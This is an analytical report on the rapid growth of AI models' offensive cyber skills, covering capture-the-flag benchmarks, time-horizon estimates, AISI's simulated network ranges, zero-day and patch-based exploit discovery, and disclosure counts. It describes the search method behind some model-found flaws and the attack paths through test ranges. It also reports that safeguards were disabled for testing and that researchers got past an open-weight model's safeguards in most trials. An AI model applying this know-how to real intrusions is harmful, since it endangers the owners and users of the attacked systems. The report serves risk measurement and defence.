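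A model can also do better because it has more computing power for each attempt. AISI controls for this by limiting every attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The rapid growth appears under this limit, so bigger budgets cannot be the cause. If anything, the limit understates the progress, because newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, on 20 recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, the Astra model ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far fewer tokens.

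Computing power and training partly overlap as explanations. During reinforcement learning, the scores of Xiaomi's models generally rose along with the length of their attempts. Training teaches a model, among other things, to make good use of a long attempt. An older model with the same computing budget might have used most of it repeating a mistake.

Better agent tools, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results, more plausibly explain part of the rise. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that connecting models to outside programs became much easier in 2024, and that many automated hacking agents followed. A model that cannot run a program can hardly test an exploit. But tools explain the later growth less well. Happe and colleagues describe an existing agent, cochise, whose success rates rose by a factor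 of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the same simple tools they had used in earlier searches for flaws, yet it wrote 181 working Firefox exploits in a test where Opus 4.6 had written two.

Xiaomi's results also suggest that the important change is in the model. During training, the model's average DeepSWE score across three sets of tools it had never trained with rose from about 50% to 66%. This would not have happened if the model had only learned the quirks of its practice tools.

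Better pretraining is the hardest of these rival explanations to dismiss. The other two explain some of what models can do in practice, but the skill rose even when testers held the budget fixed or kept the tools simple. Outsiders can't observe pretraining, and companies rarely publish comparisons of a model before and after reinforcement learning. One small exception is *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026). After reinforcement learning, the model's scores on three tests of security analysis rose by between 5.8 and 9.7 percentage points. Its score on HotpotQA, a general test that requires combining facts from several documents, rose by 45.1 points. The rewards had covered security, mathematics and following instructions. A jump that large probably means the model became better at using abilities it already had, and it shows how easily rewards can affect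 performance in other fields.

### Did the gains concentrate in code?

If rewards for checkable tasks drove progress, the greatest gains should be in fields where answers are easy to check. Programming is one such field, and so is mathematics when a program can compare the model's answer with the known one. *DéjàQ* reports that GRPO has performed strongly in mathematics, and Anthropic lists mathematical reasoning among the improvements of Opus 5 over Opus 4.8. Progress therefore extended beyond code, which is consistent with the idea that AI advances fastest where a machine can check the answer.

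Other gains are harder to explain by training on checkable tasks, because a strict program cannot judge every business report or presentation. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved most in programming, using a computer, and long office projects. It also beat Opus 4.8 on every one of Anthropic's life sciences tests, with a gain of 10.2 percentage points in organic chemistry. Xiaomi's Pro model scored 62.0 on JobBench, a test of workplace tasks, up from its predecessor's 25.0.

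Developers have also found ways to reward work that programs alone cannot check. *MiMo-V2.6* divides a professional task into many yes-or-no questions. Programs answer the factual ones, such as whether a database holds the right values, and an AI model judges the rest. For visual design, an AI grader compares several attempts and rewards the better ones. The same method could reward a model for being persuasive. These graders are less reliable than a memory-error detector, but they make the distinction between checkable and uncheckable tasks less clear.

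So the gains were broad, and those in programming were among the largest. This weakens the idea that models improved at security because it is uniquely easy to check. Office work may have improved because skills spread from programming or because the imperfect graders worked well enough, but the available results don't show which. As Wei warned, these results mostly come from tests with clear answers, so they may also leave out fields in which models have barely improved.

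### An experiment that would separate the causes

A developer could test the explanations by comparing four copies of one base model. The first, a control, would receive no further reinforcement learning. The second would train on coding tasks with everything related to security removed, the third only on exploits, and the fourth on both. These last three would get the same computing power for training. The developer would then test all four copies, with identical tools and token limits, on flaws disclosed after the base model's training data ended.

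If direct rewards for attacks are the main cause, the exploit copy should improve greatly and the programming copy hardly at all. If skills carry over, the programming copy should gain much of what the exploit copy gains. A large advantage for the mixed copy would suggest that the two kinds of practice reinforce each other. The developer could test whether checkability itself matters by adding a copy that practises on the same programming tasks but is rewarded by an AI judge instead of automatic tests. Repeating the experiment with a larger and a smaller base model would show how much depends on pretraining.

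If the base model never writes a working exploit, pass-or-fail rewards will give the exploit copy no useful signal, and the experiment will wrongly favour programming. Graded rewards would reduce this problem.

Published models provide only part of such an experiment. Opus 5 resembles the programming copy and Xiaomi's models resemble the mixed one, but they come from different base models and different companies. Independent researchers could run the full comparison on small open-weight models, but the answer might not hold for the largest models if exploitation depends on size as much as the gap between Flash and Pro suggests. Only a few companies can run the experiment at that scale, and they would have to keep the exploit copy secure afterwards.

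## Capture-the-flag results, task length and simulated networks

Outsiders can measure how much models' attack skills have risen, though they can't easily separate the causes. Most early measurements come from capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles. As models began to solve nearly all the puzzles, testers turned to the length of the tasks that models can complete and to attacks on whole simulated networks.

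### Cybench, from 2024 to saturation

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 CTF puzzles from four professional-level competitions and recorded the fastest human team's time on each, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Eight models each had one attempt at every puzzle, with at most 15 actions. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 puzzles (17.5%). Without hints, no model solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

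Less than two years later, the test could no longer rank the best models. Unofficial notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, *Section 3*, list success rates of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Testers call such a benchmark saturated because a better model could not score higher. Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 puzzles, but Opus 4.6 would still have scored 87.5% even if it had failed the other five.

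Contamination is a bigger worry. A puzzle's solution may have been in a model's training data, so the model could reproduce it without solving the puzzle. This probably had little effect on the 2024 scores, because nearly all the successes were on puzzles published after the models' training data ended. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more recent data, so its score is less certain.) But Zhang and colleagues published solutions along with the puzzles, and any later model could have been trained on them. They also report that, on another set of CTF puzzles, Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 final of a student competition but scored zero on the 2023 final, which took place after its training data ended.

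Memorization is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though. Leading models now solve some of Irregular's private challenges that no model could solve before. Some challenges in that set require a model to work out a custom network protocol or a one-off encryption scheme. The exact Cybench percentages for 2026 are less reliable than the general upward trend.

### AISI's graded tasks

AISI grades its tasks by the experience a person would need. The easiest level is for a "technical non-expert", for example a data analyst who knows little about security. The higher levels are apprentice (less than a year in the field), practitioner, and expert (typically more than ten years). The rise from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025 was at apprentice level.

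Models began solving expert tasks later than easier ones, but improved on them faster. No model completed any expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later AISI comparison in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. The gap between the first two is too small to mean much. Every leading model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

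These percentages are not directly comparable, because AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the practitioner and expert tasks but only 2.5 million on the easier ones. Success rates also depend on the software around the model. When AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools for one model, the model's success rate on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup also needed only about 13% as many tokens as the old one to reach a 25% success rate. A quick test with basic tools can therefore underestimate what a patient attacker could do with a model.

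RAND, a research organisation, asked volunteers to solve a set of CTF challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. The volunteers had eight hours, and some had a background in security, but they almost never solved the harder challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The person running it gave no expert advice and did little more than deal with stuck processes.

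The later experiments changed two things, using better models and letting them act without a person typing in their suggestions. The result still matters for misuse because a beginner gets both improvements at once. The testing was also flawed, because one model found traces of an earlier model's attack on the same target and used them to save time. Sperisen and colleagues treat this mainly as a warning about half-repaired systems, but it also means testers need to reset a target completely between attempts.

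### From success rates to a time horizon

A success rate depends on which tasks the testers chose, and it cannot rise above 100%. A time horizon avoids part of this problem by describing a model in terms of task length. AISI assigns each task the time a human expert would need, runs the model on every task, and looks at how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The usual method, which METR developed for software tasks, fits an S-shaped curve to these results. One way to write the curve is:

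odds of success = (h ÷ t)^k

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is four hours and k is 1 (both invented figures). The odds of success are then 4 to 1 (80%) on a one-hour task, 1 to 1 (50%) on a four-hour task, and 1 to 4 (20%) on a 16-hour task.

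This model has a time horizon of four hours at a 50% threshold but only one hour at an 80% threshold. Both figures are valid, but comparisons between models have to use the same threshold. AISI reports the time horizon at the 80% threshold for recent models. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble AISI's and the model can use 2.5 million tokens.

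The definition also includes a token limit. AISI deliberately set it low because, without it, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

### How fast the horizon doubled

AISI revised its estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months. The earlier estimate was the same at the 50% and 80% thresholds. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which used METR's method on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. Lyptus found that the length of task models could complete doubled every 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024. At a 50% success threshold, task length rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for Opus 4.6 and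 GPT-5.3 Codex, an increase of about 360-fold in seven years.

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth over a couple of years. Over 24 months, a quantity that doubles every 8 months grows 8-fold (three doublings), while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows roughly 34-fold (about 5.1 doublings).

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth if it held for 24 months |
|---|---|---|
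| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 5.5-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 8-fold |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 19-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 34-fold |

The last row extends a trend beyond the roughly 14 months that AISI measured. A more cautious calculation uses the 8-month doubling time for 2024 and the 4.7-month doubling time from then until February 2026, which gives about 22-fold growth over 26 months. The Lyptus rate since 2024 gives about 24-fold growth over the same period. The close agreement is partly luck, but a roughly 20-fold increase between the end of 2023 and early 2026 seems a reasonable summary of both studies.

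Leaving a single model out of AISI's data can also change the 34-fold figure to between 28-fold and 58-fold.

### What could be wrong with the human times

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. If the experts overestimated every task by the same factor, the horizon would be too long but the doubling time would be unaffected. The trend would overstate growth only if the overestimates increase with task length. For example, if the estimates were right for easy tasks but double the true time for tasks near the limit of the newest models, one of the three doublings between late 2024 and February 2026 would not be real, and the true doubling time would be about 7 months instead of 4.7. An error of that size is quite possible when people estimate how long a hard task would take.

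An earlier study shows how much the choice of human times can matter. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports that the best models of June 2025 had a 50% horizon of only 6 minutes, while AISI put the figure at over an hour at about the same time. Peters, a founder of Lyptus, took many of the human times from Cybench, which stops the clock when the fastest team in a competition finds the flag. In a discussion of *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), Peters agreed that these times are hard to compare with ordinary working times and may have made the horizons too short. Each model also had only one attempt at each task.

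Yet that study found a doubling time of about 5 months, close to the later results. Estimates of the growth rate seem to stay similar even when estimates of the horizon's length differ widely. So a horizon of 6 minutes in one study and three hours in the next does not show that models improved 30-fold in eight months.

Token limits have a similar effect. In the Lyptus study, the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million. At 5.7 months per doubling, that increase would normally take about ten months of progress, but an attacker with a bigger budget could have had it immediately. The researchers concluded that they were probably still underestimating the rate of progress, which would be true if newer models make better use of extra tokens.

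### When the tasks run out

AISI's six longest tasks each take an expert 8 to 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and also completed the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

This is a problem because the curve depends on failures. If a model fails half of the four-hour tasks, AISI can estimate its horizon fairly well, but if it never fails, horizons of 15 and 100 hours fit the data about equally well. AISI can therefore say that the two models broke the old trend, but not by how much or whether a faster trend has begun.

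Task length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, because some tasks that take a person minutes are harder for a model than others that take hours. A model with a 20-hour horizon on self-contained tasks might not be able to carry out a 20-hour attack on a company.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Cyber ranges test this more directly. Models in 2025 could not complete even the simplest ones. One of AISI's early ranges had nine flags. Models increasingly found the first but usually failed to get the second or third, even when AISI tested each stage separately.

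The Last Ones is an AISI test in which a model attacks a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The model starts without any passwords and has to find flaws, steal logins and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

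GPT-5.5 soon finished too, in 2 of 10 attempts at first and 3 of 10 in a later AISI report. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary office computers, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

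With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes could easily be luck. The first completions are stronger evidence, because a model is very unlikely to complete 32 dependent steps by accident. The attempts had a limit of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached it.

Two hand-built networks are a narrow basis for general conclusions. *RangeFactory* (2026) addresses this by using AI agents to combine isolated flaws into larger networks, then checking that each complete attack is possible. It contains 1,148 ranges with 287 different chains of attack. Leading agents were much better at breaking into the first machines than at continuing through the network. This supports AISI's practice of counting how far each attempt gets, since an early break-in is a poor predictor of later progress.

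AISI's first two ranges also contained planted flaws and almost no defences. Many real networks are badly protected too, but the results did not show how models would do against a company that followed good security advice.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, nobody deliberately planted a way in, so the model had to find a route that the designers did not know about.

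*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network as three separate groups of Windows systems, for office work, management and research. Its protections included a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for signs of attack. The model started on a computer with access to the network but had no valid login. It had to obtain the scrambled form of the main administrator password for the research systems, which would give it control of them.

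GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in a row make a success rate much below 80% unlikely, though the model could still fail sometimes. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

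According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, a weakly defended network, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. It still failed on the better defended network. AISI saw the successful models form hypotheses about the defences, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges.

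The success rate on Zero Energy rose from zero to 100% the first time AISI tested the new models on it, so it is also impossible to tell how far these models exceed what the range requires.

#### How realistic the result is

The network was easier to enter than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. This weakens the claim that the models can break into a hardened network from outside, because they skipped an intended stage of the test. It weakens the comparison between models much less, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same opening and still failed. Real networks also contain configuration mistakes, and finding them is part of an attacker's job.

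AISI had also switched off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. Credential Guard protects stored login secrets, which intruders often steal to move between Windows machines, so switching it off may have made an important part of the attack easier. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A company that installs updates promptly would have been a somewhat harder target in November, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

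Other differences are harder to weigh. The network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most organisations now rely on for logins. An attacker could not trick an employee into revealing a password or exploit a forgotten old server, so in those respects Zero Energy may have been harder to attack than a typical company. But cloud services have their own defences, which the test did not cover.

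The most important gap is that nobody responded to the attack. Monitoring software was running, but no security team or AI system looked at its alerts. In a real company, someone might notice strange activity during a 15-hour attack and disconnect the affected machines. Many organisations have nobody on duty at night, so a fast attack might still succeed. The typical GPT-6 Astra run lasted almost two days, which would give even a small team time to react.

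AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled. This is the right choice for measuring capability, because otherwise a refusal would look like a lack of skill. However, the results do not show what an ordinary customer can do with the public versions. They are more relevant to someone who gets around the safeguards or has access to a version without them. AISI said the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models reach "Critical", a capability threshold in the company's safety framework. But AISI did not measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker.

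### Where GPT-6 Astra still failed

In September 2026, Irregular published a broader assessment of GPT-6 Astra. Its largest set of tasks, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware without planted flaws. Each task has a goal that a program can check, and Irregular sorts the tasks by how difficult it expects them to be. A second set, CyScenarioBench, consists of long attacks with several stages, and a third consists of short tasks on particular skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

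| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, up from 34. Progress over the year was steepest on the long attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten at least once.

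GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Expert predictions of difficulty are evidently only a rough guide to how well a model will do, which is another reason for caution about time horizons based on estimates of how long tasks take humans.

No such doubt applies to the Elite challenges, which neither model solved. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is consistent with its perfect record on Zero Energy because the tests differ. An Elite challenge may require finding a new flaw in a single, very carefully protected product, whereas a network has many machines and many possible mistakes in how they fit together, and an attacker usually needs only one such mistake. The Elite result also covers only GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.2 Astra, which was clearly faster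 on Zero Energy.

The evasion result may matter more for real attacks. Between the two models, the success rate on short exploitation tasks rose to 100%, but the rate for evading detection hardly changed. Models seem to have improved least at evasion, though Irregular's set contains only 22 short tasks across all three skills, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. The best-known ranges cannot reveal this weakness because they are undefended, and nothing happens to a model that sets off an alarm.

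### Adding a defender

Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although they admit that such tests are much more expensive and depend on how good the defenders are. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes using AI agents as the defenders. On ranges without such defenders, its attacking agent succeeded in 41% to 100% of attempts, depending on the scenario, and took full control of every network in a group of professional and military exercises with more than 20 machines each.

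An AI defender would keep the test from becoming too easy, because it can improve along with the attacker. But if both improve at the same rate, the attacker's success rate stays flat even though its skill has increased. Testers who want to track capability would have to run every new model against the same version of the defender. To estimate risk, they would need to use the defender that companies use and update it as often as the companies do.

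## Finding and exploiting flaws in real software

Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on zero-days, which are previously unreported flaws, because a model can solve an old puzzle by remembering its published solution. If a model reports a new flaw and the software's developers confirm it, memorization cannot explain the discovery. The model may recognize a pattern from older flaws, but human researchers do that too. Real code is also a harder test because there may be nothing to find.

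### From SQLite to Firefox

Google's Big Sleep, a joint project of its Project Zero security team and DeepMind AI laboratory, found a zero-day in the database software SQLite in October 2024, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams entered systems that found and repaired flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA reported that the systems found 18 real flaws in addition to ones the organisers had planted for the contest.

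By early 2026 a general-purpose model could find flaws in much larger numbers. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

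Mozilla then tested Mythos Preview and fixed 271 flaws in a single release, Firefox 150. This is good evidence that the flaws were real, because Mozilla had to do the work of fixing them. It is weaker evidence of the model's ability, because the increase from 22 to 271 also reflects better methods. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and much better techniques for steering them and filtering their reports.

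### How Mythos Preview searched

Carlini and colleagues placed a program and its source code in an isolated environment without internet access and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that handles logins might get a 5. Separate copies of the model then worked through the files, starting with the highest ratings. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws, and wrote a report if it found something. A final copy filtered out reports of trivial problems.

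The oldest flaw found this way was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD's code for updating this list lacked one check, which seemed harmless. It also contained an unsafe step that seemed unreachable, because a single number would have had to meet two contradictory conditions. Mythos Preview found that the missing check allowed a number so extreme that the computer's arithmetic went wrong and both conditions appeared true. An outsider could use this to crash the machine over a network. Reviewers may have missed the combination for so long because each mistake is easy to dismiss alone.

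About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. The total is a better guide to what a similar search would cost an attacker, and it is still low compared with employing an expert for months.

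Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of a server. It did this without human help after the initial request. An independent company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. The newer model's advantage in this case was its ability to work alone, which matters most to an attacker with no expertise. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

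### From a crash to control

Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Anthropic regularly runs its models on roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source software (places where a program accepts outside data). Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of the program on ten targets, which Opus 4.6 never did.

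The gap between 2 and 181 working Firefox exploits is much larger. Both models worked on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. The totals count successful attempts, and several attempts can exploit the same flaw. The models attacked the engine in isolation, so the exploits did not have to get past the rest of the browser's defences.

The table adds results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym from Cheng and colleagues.

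| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: successful exploit attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source programs: targets fully controlled | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench: flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code, of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved through the intended flaw, of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved through any flaw | 36 | 226 |

Mythos Preview did about 90 times as well as Opus 4.6 on Firefox but only about ten times as well on ExploitGym's intended flaws. The Firefox ratio is fragile because Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice, and a third success would have reduced the ratio to about 60. The tenfold difference is probably a better guide to the gap between the models, although most standard defences were off in that test.

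The flaws in both benchmarks were already public, so memorization is possible again, but one ExploitBench result makes it unlikely to be the whole explanation. For a flaw from 2023, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the benchmark, had once discussed the approach Mythos Preview used with another exploit writer, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about it.

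Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did better when the attacker already had an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen such cases, it combined two to four flaws to gain full control. In another test, Carlini and colleagues gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It selected 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those.

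#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the training data might have contained solutions, so it built a second version of the test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this version. During the test, Astra also discovered two zero-days, which it could not have memorised, and used them in an exploit. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a file.

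OpenAI tested Astra with the access it gives to approved defenders, so an ordinary customer would get less help. The second version of the benchmark is also internal, so other researchers cannot repeat the test.

#### Simulated thefts from smart contracts

To reduce the memorization problem, Cheng and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 12 attacks on smart contracts that became public after every tested model's training data ended. Each model had eight attempts per contract. Mythos Preview stole a simulated $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next best model, and was the only one to exploit all 12 contracts.

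Cheng and colleagues also calculate that the money taken in simulation by Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5 has doubled every 0.7 months. That rate would mean more than 100,000-fold growth in a year, so it cannot describe skill in any ordinary sense. The amount taken depends on how much money each contract holds, and a model can double its total by learning to exploit one contract that holds a lot of money. The number of contracts exploited would be a steadier measure, but 12 contracts are too few to give a reliable trend.

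### Exploits from published fixes

A fix can help attackers find the flaw it repairs, because they can compare the old code with the new. Users remain exposed until the update reaches them, a period called the patch gap.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's models could write exploits from 18 published fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, and the first took just under an hour. Opus 4.8 wrote two. The fixes were typically public for 19 days before Mozilla released the Firefox version that contained them.

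Windows is harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code, so the models had to compare compiled programs. Mythos Preview still turned eight of 21 fixes into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. No other model in the test produced one. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them. Microsoft based those ratings on what human attackers could do, so they may no longer be a safe guide to which updates can wait.

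Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, but in October 2026 Epoch AI got a similar result with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that an attacker would have had when each version of Firefox came out. It produced working exploits for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. Unlike the earlier exploits of the JavaScript engine, these attacks got past the defences of the whole browser.

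The $1,000 excludes much of the cost. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A first-time attacker would have to pay some of that too, though one person could do the preparation and share it with others. The six successes were also not independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same unpublished flaw to get around Firefox's protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Ament and colleagues reported it, and similar attacks should now be harder. Attempts to attack Google's Chrome failed despite about another $100,000 of computing.

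No safeguard interrupted the work, although Ament and colleagues described it to the model as a security exercise. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that these safeguards are weak, but Epoch AI's experience supports the finding. Safeguards on an open-weight model are a weak barrier in any case, because users can modify the model.

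Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. This practice may have helped the open-weight model approach skills that Anthropic says Mythos Preview gained without explicit training. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, so restricting a model seems to delay the spread of its abilities by months rather than years.

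### Monthly disclosures doubled

The number of publicly reported flaws has risen, as would be expected if models make flaws easier to find. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026, 10,477 in July and 10,740 in August. Individual companies show the same pattern. For example, Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier (The Star, *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026*, 2026).

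It is much harder to estimate how much of the rise is due to AI. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 442 CVEs (numbered entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws) that the public record links to Anthropic, or about 0.5% of the year's total. This is far too low as an estimate of AI's overall effect, because it leaves out other developers' models and because a company that uses AI to find a flaw in its own product need not mention the AI. Google also says that public data undercounts flaws found by AI.

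Another approach is to estimate how many disclosures there would have been if earlier growth had continued. Greig (2026), in *Google*, cites US government figures showing that submissions to the national vulnerability database grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were a third higher than a year earlier. If disclosures had kept growing by a third per year from January's level, there would have been about 6,000 in August. The actual figure was roughly 4,700 higher, so about 44% of August's disclosures were above the earlier trend. This estimate is rough because an unusual January would change it, and AI may already have contributed to the earlier growth.

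AI may not explain all of that excess. Greig reports that many of the year's disclosures came from a handful of companies, including Oracle and the router firmware company Totolink. More people are also looking for flaws. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), vulnerability reports on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, quadrupled in the first three months of 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, while the number of people filing them more than doubled. Reports per person therefore rose less than twofold. But AI may also have brought in the new reporters by letting people without much training find their first flaw, so its effect cannot be cleanly separated from the effect of having more reporters.

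The GitHub increase came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so that model cannot have caused it. Epoch AI found that after the announcement, the monthly number of high- and critical-severity flaws rose to more than 3.5 times the previous record. In a later analysis, Epoch AI (2026) revised that record from about 440 flaws to about 490, which makes the jump somewhat smaller. It attributes the rise partly to easier discovery and partly to greater interest in looking for flaws.

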